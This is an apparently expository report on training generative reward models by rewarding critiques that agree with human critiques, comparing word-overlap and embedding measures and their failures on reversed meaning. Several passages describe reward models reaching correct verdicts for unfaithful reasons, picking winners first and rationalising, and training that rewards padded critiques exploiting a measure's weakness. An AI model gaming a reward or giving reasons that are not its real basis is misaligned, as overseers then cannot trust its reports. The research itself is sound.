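# Measuring agreement between machine critiques and human critiques as a training signal

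## Why reward models are trained on human critiques

A reward model scores or ranks the responses of another model, usually a large language model, so that developers can use the scores in training. Many reward models return only a number. A generative reward model first writes a critique, a short text on what is right or wrong with the responses, and then gives its verdict. Since the beginning of 2026, researchers have trained several such models by rewarding critiques that agree with what human judges wrote about the same responses. This requires a way to score how well two pieces of free text agree. The available methods respond to quite different features of the texts, so the choice of method determines what the reward model learns.

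### Reward models and preference labels

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model rates the answers, and developers adjust the language model towards the highly rated ones. Developers use a reward model for the ratings because people could not read answers as fast as training produces them. For a sum or a computer program, a simple rule can often check the result instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such rule can tell whether a story is engaging. Developers still depend on human judgement for that.

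Reward models are usually trained on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses a human annotator judged better. A conventional reward model gives each response a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels.

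A label records a choice but not the reason for it, so a reward model trained on labels can learn to reward the wrong feature, commonly length. One conventional reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* preferred a concise correct response to a concise incorrect one in 84.6% of cases. When the incorrect response was long, the rate fell to 59.8%.

A generative reward model has to state reasons before it chooses, which should tie the choice more closely to the particular case. The measured benefit is modest. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained to write critiques as well as scores had accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than standard reward models and language-model judges. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a test set of response pairs, against 82.4% for the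 best conventional model, but it needed more than 100 times as much computation per judgement. The two also started from different base models, so the critiques may not account for the whole difference.

### How GRPO uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the model doesn't need an example answer to copy. The 2026 work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional value function to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several outputs to the same prompt as its baseline, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *RM-R1* (2025), which presents a family of generative reward models.

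For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, and the reward function scores every one of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

advantage = (reward of this output − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one. To keep training stable, it limits the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

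Generative reward models have mostly been trained with an outcome reward of 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it does not. If six of eight outputs in a group have the correct verdict, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training reinforces the six correct outputs equally, whether their critiques are careful or absurd. If all eight verdicts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, however bad the critiques are.

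### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A reward model that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, so it can earn the outcome reward half of the time by guessing at random. Wang, Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, built their case on this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026). They contrast the task with mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that false reasoning seldom arrives at the right one. Developers drop mathematical questions with few possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions, from the training data or rewrite them as fill-in questions, but a comparison of two responses can't be changed in this way.

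In one of the team's examples, two responses, A and B, explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rated both as factually correct and chose A for its better structure. The human annotator also chose A, but because B contained historical errors. An outcome reward gives the model full credit for choosing A, even though the main factual claim in its critique is false.

To measure how common such cases are, the team ran several models on pairs from HelpSteer3, a public collection of human judgements. The critique was flawed in 26.10% of correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model in the *RM-R1* family. This mismatch was extremely rare on mathematics problems. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

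These percentages count a machine critique as "flawed" if Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a low score for similarity to the human critique, whether or not it contained errors. A critique that made a true and important point could therefore count as flawed because the annotator had left that point out. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models under test, so it scored its own critiques, and its figure was the lowest of the three. The Qwen-Character team checked this kind of scoring against 49 critiques that it had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro got between 3 and 10 of them wrong, depending on the similarity formula, and an error rate of 6% to 20% is not small beside a result of 26%. Models probably do often choose correctly for poor reasons, but how often depends on the measure.

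*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from another Alibaba group, includes a case in which a human expert and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose between two sets of advertising slogans, A and B, for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. All three chose B. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that A broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini gave none of the four. It praised B's emoji and credited B with respecting the limit because B's heading stated that it did.

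RLHF uses only the reward model's verdict, but both papers argue that the reasons matter even when the verdict is right, because a model rewarded for lucky guesses learns shortcuts that fail on responses unlike those it trained on. Both therefore add a process reward for the critique itself to the outcome reward for the label.

The cheapest way to grade the critique would be to ask a language model whether it is correct. The Qwen-Character team tried this on 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 36 of them, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini on 24, which is about chance. When GPT-5 mini compared each critique with a human critique of the same responses, it agreed with the labels on between 36 and 42. The sample is tiny, but this result is the most direct evidence for using human critiques, since a weak grader did much better when it had one to compare against.

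### HelpSteer3

Human critiques are scarce because most preference datasets contain only labels. Both Alibaba papers take their human critiques from HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released under an open licence in March 2025. Its preference part has 40,476 pairs of responses, generated by 17 language models from prompts in real chatbot conversations. Slightly under half of the pairs concern general requests, and the rest cover science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

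Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for this part. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering. Annotators could search the web but not use language models. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. Each gave a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better) and justified it in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words). NVIDIA kept the three annotations with the closest scores and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Because NVIDIA filtered by score, the remaining critiques of a pair may still give quite different reasons.

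The justifications are short, averaging 215 characters. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, about half contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 31% contain one related to length or detail. The guidelines forbid vague statements and lists. They also require each justification to begin by saying that "@Response 1" is slightly better, better or much better than "@Response 2", or the reverse, so any two justifications share some wording before either annotator gives a reason.

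A second part of the dataset contains longer critiques of 50 to 250 words, each about a single response. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected these from over 7,000 annotators for *HelpSteer3* because they thought a rating gave too little information. For example, a low mark for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is in a thousand-word response.

Each critique is one person's opinion, and some are wrong. The page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset shows three critiques of one response, a JavaScript program that scrambles a sentence. One annotator found that the program inserts the wrong letter between the others. Another called the code fully correct. The third complained that it neither reverses the words nor enforces the 20-word limit, although the code shown does both. A machine critique that agreed with the third annotator would repeat these errors.

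### One task and five machine critiques

A small invented case is enough to show how measures of agreement come apart. A user asks for a summary of a drug study in under 50 words and wants the sample size included. Two models respond, and a human annotator prefers Response A:

"Response A is better because it gives the correct sample size of 120, which Response B gets wrong, though Response A runs over the 50-word limit."

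This human critique contains three critique points (self-contained judgements). The last one counts against the response the annotator preferred. Five machine critiques of the same pair of responses follow.

| Name | Machine critique |
|---|---|
| PARAPHRASE | "B misstates how many people took part; A reports the figure accurately but is too long." |
| REVERSAL | "Response B is better because it gives the correct sample size of 120. Response A gets the sample size wrong. Response B runs over the 50-word limit." |
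| GENERIC | "Response A is clearer, more detailed and more helpful." |
| PADDED | The three human points, then seven more that match nothing in the human critique, such as a remark on A's formal tone. |
| NEW POINT | "Response B says the drug caused recovery, but the study found only a correlation." |

If each critique ends in the verdict its text supports, four of the five choose A and receive the same outcome reward. REVERSAL receives less, but the outcome reward cannot separate PARAPHRASE, which rewords the annotator's judgements, from GENERIC, which would fit almost any pair of responses. NEW POINT is an awkward case because its criticism is true, and arguably more serious than anything the annotator mentioned, but the human critique contains no matching point.

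A measure of agreement must meet three requirements to serve as a reward. First, it must track substance, so PARAPHRASE should score high even though it shares few words with the human critique, and REVERSAL should score low even though it shares nearly all of them.

The agreement measure must also be stable, so that the same two critiques get about the same score on a second run or from a different scoring program. Stability is especially important with GRPO because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. When eight critiques are equally good, small random differences between their scores become advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

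Finally, the measure must stay accurate when a model is trained to maximize it, and meeting the other two requirements does not guarantee this. A measure may rank ordinary critiques well and still have a weakness that they seldom expose. GRPO reinforces outputs that score above their group's average, including those that do so only because of that weakness. If the seven extra points in PADDED carry no penalty and one of them occasionally matches, training will produce longer and longer lists.

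## What it means for two critiques to agree

Two critiques agree in substance when they make the same judgement about the same feature of the same response, whatever words they use. Such a judgement has five parts:

- target: the response, or the passage in it, that the judgement is about
- aspect: the quality in question, such as accuracy, length or tone
- direction: praise or blame
- evidence: the particular fact behind the judgement, such as the figure of 120
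- weight: how much the judgement counts towards the verdict

Researchers combine these parts differently in their matching rules. Wang and colleagues of the Qwen-Character team require the same meaning and the same stance, so "Response A is more detailed" matches only similar praise of A. They account for weight by counting only reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. For reviews of scientific papers, *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) requires two reviewers to allege the same failure and agree on what would resolve it.

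Critics often get some parts of a critique right and others wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, includes a test in which 11 models looked for 717 known issues in mathematical papers. The models also gave the exact severity, the right type of target and, for formal results, the right label for only 41% to 56% of the issues they found. A measure based only on whether a model found the issue would count all the found issues as agreement.

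The five machine critiques of the drug-study summaries fail in different places.

| Machine critique | Where it departs from the human critique |
|---|---|
| PARAPHRASE | Evidence, slightly: it leaves out the figure of 120 and the 50-word limit. The other parts match. |
| REVERSAL | Direction on the sample size, where it praises B and blames A. Target on length, where it faults B instead of A. |
| GENERIC | Aspect and evidence: it praises A for clarity, detail and helpfulness, and cites nothing from either response. |
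| PADDED | Weight: the sample size is one topic among ten remarks, and nothing shows that it decided the verdict. |
| NEW POINT | Evidence: it faults B for inaccuracy, as the human does, but because of a different error. |

NEW POINT shows why the definition should include evidence. A matcher that compared only target, aspect and direction would reduce both critiques to "B is inaccurate" and count them as a match. But one critique is about the sample size and the other is about a false claim of causation, so correcting the first error would leave the second in place.

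### Hard cases

A broad point can cover two narrow ones. Suppose the human writes that B gets the sample size wrong and mistakes a correlation for a cause, and the machine writes that B "misreports the study". The machine's remark is true of both errors, but a critic who had noticed neither could have written it. Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use two rules to limit the credit such remarks receive. Each machine reason can match only one human reason, and a reason that does not locate the fault scores zero. The one-to-one rule works less well when the human writes the broad remark and the machine names both errors, because only one of the machine's reasons can match even though its critique is better.

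Critics also describe the same fault at different levels of detail. "B gets the sample size wrong" and "B reports 210 participants instead of 120" describe the same error. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives partial credit in such cases, in quarter-point steps. In one of its examples, the three human reasons were about confusing characters, a poor fit with the prompt and the development of the setting. The critique from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash touched weakly on the characters and missed the rest, so it scored 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3%. Partial credit makes sense when the machine critique is vaguer than the human one, but when the machine critique is more specific, the extra detail may be wrong, and the human critique can't be used to check it.

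The most awkward case is when two people see the same faults but reach opposite verdicts. A second annotator might accept every point in the human critique of the drug-study summaries and still prefer B, because the user set a strict word limit. The two critiques would differ only in how much weight they gave each point, so a score that counted matching points would be perfect. The 2026 training methods avoid rewarding such a machine critique by giving no process reward when its verdict differs from the preference label.

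Annotators also disagree with one another, so someone has to decide before training how much each criticism counts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to merge three annotators' critiques into one reference. The researchers instruct the model to favor an annotator who points out an objective error over one who expresses a taste, and to discount one annotator's nitpick if the others praise the core of the response. These rules are sensible, but the researchers chose them, and the annotators may have weighed the criticisms differently.

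### Correctness, usefulness and faithfulness

Agreement is a relation between two critiques, so it doesn't establish that either one describes the responses correctly. A machine critique can agree with a mistaken annotator, as in the JavaScript example from HelpSteer3. It can also be correct without agreeing with anything, as with NEW POINT.

A critique may match the human critique exactly and still not be useful. "A gives the correct sample size", for example, does not help anyone revise A. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) calls for critiques of video captions that are accurate, complete and constructive, where a constructive critique explains how to fix the fault. Its experiments degrade one property at a time to isolate the effect of each. A critique can also be useful without being wholly correct. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny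 and colleagues (2024) compare a critique that describes a serious bug but adds a false claim with one that makes two accurate quibbles. The first is arguably more useful, so they had people rate completeness, false or petty complaints, and overall helpfulness separately.

Researchers can test whether a critique is useful by having a model use it to revise the response. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) did this with summaries. Revision with a critique beat revision without one only when the model had first selected the most helpful of several critiques, and the results were noisy. The Qwen-Character team let the editing model change only what the critique mentioned, so that any improvement had to come from the critique.

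A critique is faithful if it gives the real basis for the model's verdict. A reward model might choose a response because it is longer, then write a critique that matches the human's in every part, including a point about sample size. A model that had actually checked the sample size could write the same critique, so comparing the texts could not distinguish the two models.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* offers indirect evidence on faithfulness. After training with an outcome reward alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. The researchers suspect that the model often picked a winner first and then praised it. When training also rewarded agreement, the share fell to 0.05%. But a model that picks first can also learn to write comparative reasons, so the fall does not show that the model's verdicts now depend on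 its reasons. When the researchers rewarded agreement alone, the model gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. A more direct test would be to correct the sample size in B and see whether the verdict changes.

A model's critiques may also omit something that affects its judgement. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of having a model choose the better of two summaries. One relied on the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and the other on whether its written critiques identified valid and severe flaws. The estimates led to better choices, and the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models. The researchers concluded that the models may have detected problems that they did not put into words.

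### The argument for rewarding agreement

The case for using agreement as a training reward has four premises:

1. The human critique is correct.
2. It is complete enough.
3. A sound machine critique of the same responses would say the same.
4. The measure detects this.

If all four hold, a high score identifies a sound critique, and training will produce more of them. Each has exceptions, but a reward can be useful despite some error. Random errors mostly slow learning down, while systematic errors are more serious because the model learns them.

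Human critiques are certainly not always correct. In one of the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries and later judged the critiques that others had made of them. They considered 73% of the critiques written without machine help valid, which leaves about a quarter that were not. (They may have been hard on criticism of their own work.)

The best reply is that a model will have difficulty learning one person's slip. If an annotator misreads a program, little in the program helps a model predict the misreading, and other examples will outweigh it. Merging several people's critiques also removes some slips, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* discards vague or conflicting statements. The reply fails for mistakes that many annotators share, such as taking a confident tone for accuracy, because a model can predict those. Merging does not help with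 shared mistakes either, because Lai and colleagues explicitly instruct the merging model not to use its own knowledge to overrule the annotators.

### What human critics leave out

The most serious objection is that human critiques leave things out. People mention the few points that strike them, and the HelpSteer3 annotators had only one or two sentences. Suppose eight machine critiques of the drug-study summaries all contain the human's points, and one adds, correctly, that B mistakes correlation for cause. If unmatched points lower the score, GRPO makes that critique less likely, and the model learns to leave out true faults that annotators tend to miss.

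Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI documented such omissions well before anyone used critiques in this way. They asked people to list every flaw in a summary, with no time limit. People who also saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws. Without the critiques, people found something to criticize in 54% of the model-written summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With the critiques, they criticized 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9.

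The experiment included deliberately misleading summaries to test whether the additional flaws were real or just bad criticism. Each contained a flaw its author had planted. Unaided readers found it 27% of the time and aided readers 45%, while the share of valid critiques hardly changed (73% unaided, 71% aided). Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were major or critical. Even people whose only task was to list flaws missed most of the planted ones, and the HelpSteer3 annotators had a much looser task.

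McAleese and colleagues extended the work to computer code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to write critiques. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the shortness of the human reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

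CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators who saw no critique gave answers first rated "flawless" a rating that low only 6% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, but they suggest that the original annotators missed a fair number of real faults.

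Experts also miss things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers had a higher share of comments that were correct, significant and well supported than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, and they raised valid criticisms that the human reviewers had missed. The study recommends judging AI reviews by those three standards instead of treating human reviews as the gold standard, advice that conflicts with rewarding agreement.

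Machines also miss concerns that humans raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares three AI coding tools with human reviewers of instruction files for AI agents. The humans had raised 1,912 concerns. The tools raised only 5% to 7% of those that someone could check against facts, and at most 2.2% of those about whether an instruction should exist at all. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed, which suggests that most of these were worth raising. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) finds a similar division in reviews of research papers, where humans raise more of the abstract concerns and AI systems more of the concrete technical ones. Rewarding a machine for matching human points is therefore most useful where judgement is involved. A penalty for unmatched points does the most damage on technical faults, because the machine is more likely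 to have noticed something there that the human did not.

Defenders of the reward can answer that a critic can learn what matters from omissions, because annotators leave out what they think unimportant. Judging what matters is a real weakness of machine reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when an AI system reviewed papers for the AAAI-26 conference, authors and organizers preferred its reviews to human ones for technical accuracy but found that it had difficulty judging which problems were significant. But an annotator who does not mention the false causal claim may have thought it minor or may never have seen it, and the critique reads the same in both cases.

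Another defence is that many unmatched points deserve a penalty. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT invented bugs and made petty complaints much more often than people did. It is hard to know how many of the extra points are true without an independent check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The researchers published both figures without saying which was right.

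A more practical answer is to leave unmentioned points out of the score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train one model to list the key points that a good critique should cover and another to label each as MATCH, MISSING or INCORRECT. With m, u and e standing for the number of points under each label, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Misstating a key point lowers the score more than omitting it, and anything outside the list has no effect. If the list consists of the human's three points, PARAPHRASE scores 1 with or without the false causal claim. This removes the penalty for thoroughness, but only for critiques that also cover the list, so NEW POINT by itself scores 0. The drawback is that PADDED also scores 1, whether its seven extra remarks are true or false. The model that writes the lists learned from human critiques, so it may include a point that one annotator forgot,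 but it is less likely to include a kind of point that annotators seldom make.

### When sound critics give different reasons

Two critiques can both be correct and overlap little, so even a correct and fairly complete human critique may not be the only good one. The 11 models in *K2-Horizon* together found 645 of the 717 issues, but only 32 issues were found by all 11. The models were looking for every fault in a long paper, which leaves more room to differ than choosing between two short responses does.

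Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same verdict and that strict matching could penalize some of them, but they argue that this seldom happens with capable models. On HelpSteer3, when OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning chose the right response, its critique failed to match the reference in only 11.7% of cases, compared with 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers infer that the reasons behind a good preference label are fairly objective.

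That inference is too strong. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, both merged the human critiques into references and judged the matches, so some of the convergence may reflect tendencies that language models share. The test also checks only whether a critique identifies the decisive factors. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measured how many of the human reasons a model recovered, and the best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. Together, the results suggest that capable critics usually agree on the main reason and differ on the rest. They support a reward based only on decisive reasons better than one that requires the annotator's whole list.

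The measure may also fail to detect agreement that exists. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, the Qwen-Character team's test gave a rate of flawed critiques more than twice as high as Lai and colleagues' test did. A difference in strictness need not matter for training, because GRPO uses only relative scores within a group, so a uniformly strict measure gives the same advantages as a lenient one. But GRPO cannot correct a wrong order, such as a higher score for REVERSAL than for PARAPHRASE.

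## How word overlap and embedding similarity score a critique

The oldest measures of agreement, which also take the least compute, count the words that two critiques share, so they wrongly rank REVERSAL far above PARAPHRASE. Text embeddings, which turn each critique into a list of numbers, are better at recognizing a paraphrase, but many of them still place a sentence closer to its negation than to a rewording.

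### Word overlap

The simplest measure counts single words. Precision is the share of the machine's words that the human also used, and recall is the share of the human's words that the machine used. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, works out as

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in machine critique + words in human critique)

If we ignore punctuation and capitals and count "50-word" as two words, the human critique of the drug-study summaries has 27 words and REVERSAL has 28. They share 24, so F1 is 48/55, or 0.87. PARAPHRASE has 16 words and shares only "A", "B", "is" and "the" with the human critique, so its F1 is 8/43, or 0.19. Its points about the sample size and the length add nothing to its score.

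BLEU, a measure from machine translation, extends the count to sequences of up to four words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula, which with the usual equal weights is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that occur in the reference text, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. The counts are "clipped", so a sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. REVERSAL has "sample size" twice and the human critique has it once, so only one counts. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of short texts because a critique of three words that all appear in the reference could otherwise score too well on precision alone. It equals 1 if the machine text is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the machine text.

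For REVERSAL the four shares are 24/28, 17/27, 13/26 and 11/25, there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU comes to 0.59. PARAPHRASE has no two-word sequence in common with the human critique, so the product is zero. (Many implementations add a small constant to avoid exact zeros.)

ROUGE-L, from summarization research, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length replaces the number of shared words in the F1 formula. For REVERSAL the series has 22 words, so the score is 44/55, or 0.80. The only five words of the human critique outside the series are "which", "though" and the three letters that identify the response each point is about.

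| Machine critique | Single-word F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSAL | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NEW POINT | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0 |
| GENERIC | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

PARAPHRASE, the only one of the four that agrees with the annotator in substance, comes last on ROUGE-L, behind even GENERIC. (PADDED has no fixed wording, so it has no score.)

The 2026 training methods that withhold the process reward when the verdict is wrong would give REVERSAL no reward. They would still reward the following critique, which reaches the annotator's verdict but reverses all of the annotator's reasons: "Response A is better because it is under the 50-word limit, though it gets the sample size wrong, which Response B gets right." Its single-word F1 is 0.75, four times that of PARAPHRASE.

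HelpSteer3's prescribed opening makes the problem worse, because "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2" contains the same seven words as the opposite claim. In the shortest justifications, two annotators who disagree completely can use mostly the same words. BLEU accepts several references and credits a sequence that occurs in any of them, so using all three annotators' critiques would give a paraphrase more chances to match. It would also let a machine critique get credit for matching phrases from annotators who contradict each other.

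### Sentence embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 produces 768 of them. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The raw values are hard to interpret. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that sentence pairs that people considered dissimilar mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.8, and between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family of encoders. This need not matter for GRPO, which depends only on how the critiques in a group compare with one another.

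Developers typically train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust the network until the vectors of paired texts are closer to each other than to those of other texts. Most of the other texts are on different topics, so the encoder can usually identify the pair by topic alone, and training does little to make it register whether two texts on the same topic agree. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that encoders also learn what words mean from the words around them. Opposites such as "correct" and "wrong" appear in similar contexts and therefore get similar vectors.

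The human ratings that researchers use to test encoders have a similar bias. On the standard scale, as Cao describes it, 0 means two sentences are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent and 1 that they mean the same. It is unclear what score a contradictory pair such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" should get.

This training makes encoders tolerant of rewording. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) used two language models to paraphrase the inputs of 19 English test sets. The average score of three encoders, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell only from 70.45 to 66.50 with one paraphrasing model and to 68.14 with the other. An encoder should therefore place PARAPHRASE much closer to the human critique than word counts do. But REVERSAL shares both its topic and its words with the human critique.

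### Tests on reversed meaning

Cao compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders rated the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth rated the two equally. With gte-base, the cosine similarity to the headline was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation.

Cao then repeated the comparison on a standard set of sentence pairs, using ten encoders. When people had rated the two sentences as nearly unrelated, the first sentence's embedding was closer to that of its own negation than to that of its partner in 99.27% of cases. This is reasonable, since the negation keeps the topic. The figure was 51.57% for roughly equivalent sentences and about 23% for the most similar ones. Two critiques of the same response are seldom as similar as those last pairs, so the 51.57% figure is probably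 more relevant.

Embedding similarity sometimes avoids these errors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) includes a small check in which the encoder GTE-large compared a reference answer with a language model's answer and with a negation of the reference. It scored the model's answer as closer to the reference than the negation.

Differences of opinion are a harder test and closer to what critiques contain. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, collected comments from online deliberations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once to reverse the stance but keep the wording, and once to keep the stance but change the wording. This is almost the same contrast as the one between REVERSAL and PARAPHRASE. In one example, a commenter argued that something should be legal because religion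 has no place in politics. Using the encoder Sentence-T5-XL, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.87 for the reversed version and 0.82 for the agreeing version.

An encoder that guessed would rank the agreeing version first in about half of these 875 cases. Three of the four encoders did far worse. The last column of the table gives their accuracy after retraining on artificial examples of the same type.

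| Encoder | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% | 32.8% |

The same encoders performed reasonably well on ordinary comments. They correctly predicted which of two statements a participant would prefer in 58% to 65% of cases. Participants' approval rate was also about 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the statements most similar to their own comments than for the least similar ones.

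Blair and colleagues explain the contrast by splitting the cosine into two parts. If a is the original comment, p the agreeing version and n the reversed one, then

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = difference in stance + difference in everything else

where "everything else" includes wording and style. Cosine gives both terms the same weight. In ordinary text they tend to have the same sign, since people who agree often use similar words, and the encoder gets the right answer partly for the wrong reason. In the rewritten comments the signs differ, and the wording usually wins. An encoder could pass a test on ordinary critiques in the same way and then fail once training had produced critiques in which wording and judgement no longer go together.

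Encoders newer than these four may be no better. On the ordinary comments, the largest of the Voyage 4 encoders, released in 2026, scored 60.5%, while the much older Sentence-T5-XL scored 65.2%.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a "drift guard" already in use, which compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The guard raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning or the 15 that preserved it. One rewrite turned an order to withhold a study drug into an order to administer it, yet its cosine similarity to the original was 0.96.

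Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because unfaithful rewrites also often scored above faithful ones. Frias reports the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than an unfaithful one, where 0.5 is chance. Across two sets of rewrites, this probability was 0.43 and 0.44 for negations, and 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities or units. Changed quantities matter for critiques because a critique point may be entirely about a wrong number, such as 210 instead of 120.

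Exchanging A and B, by contrast, keeps every word and changes only the roles. There is less recent evidence on this kind of change. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 collection by Zhang and colleagues of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Models failed on these pairs until researchers trained them on such examples. The 2026 audit has no figures for swapped names.

### How much of the failure is due to wording

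Frias's main finding is a reason for caution about all of these tests. People reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by changing most of the words. In Frias's material, reversed sentences shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful paraphrases shared about 6%. A test built from such pairs cannot show whether an encoder fails to capture meaning or captures both meaning and wording.

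To separate the effect of meaning from that of word overlap, Frias wrote reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap. With the natural pairing, every paraphrase scored below every reversal in 13 of 18 comparisons. With matched overlap, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase above the reversal with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90. The encoder in the drift guard stayed near chance, at 0.54 and 0.44 on the two tasks. There were only ten pairs of each type, but the difference between the two designs is too large to be due to sampling error.

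So the better encoders do detect a reversal, but differences in wording can affect the similarity score more. Which result applies to reward training depends on how the critiques in a GRPO group differ. They all come from one model answering one prompt, so their wording may vary less than that of PARAPHRASE and REVERSAL, and the matched comparison may be the better guide. But the human critique comes from a different writer, so a machine critique that happens to use the annotator's vocabulary will have an advantage over one that makes the same judgement in other words. None of these studies tested critiques, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

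### Training encoders to notice stance

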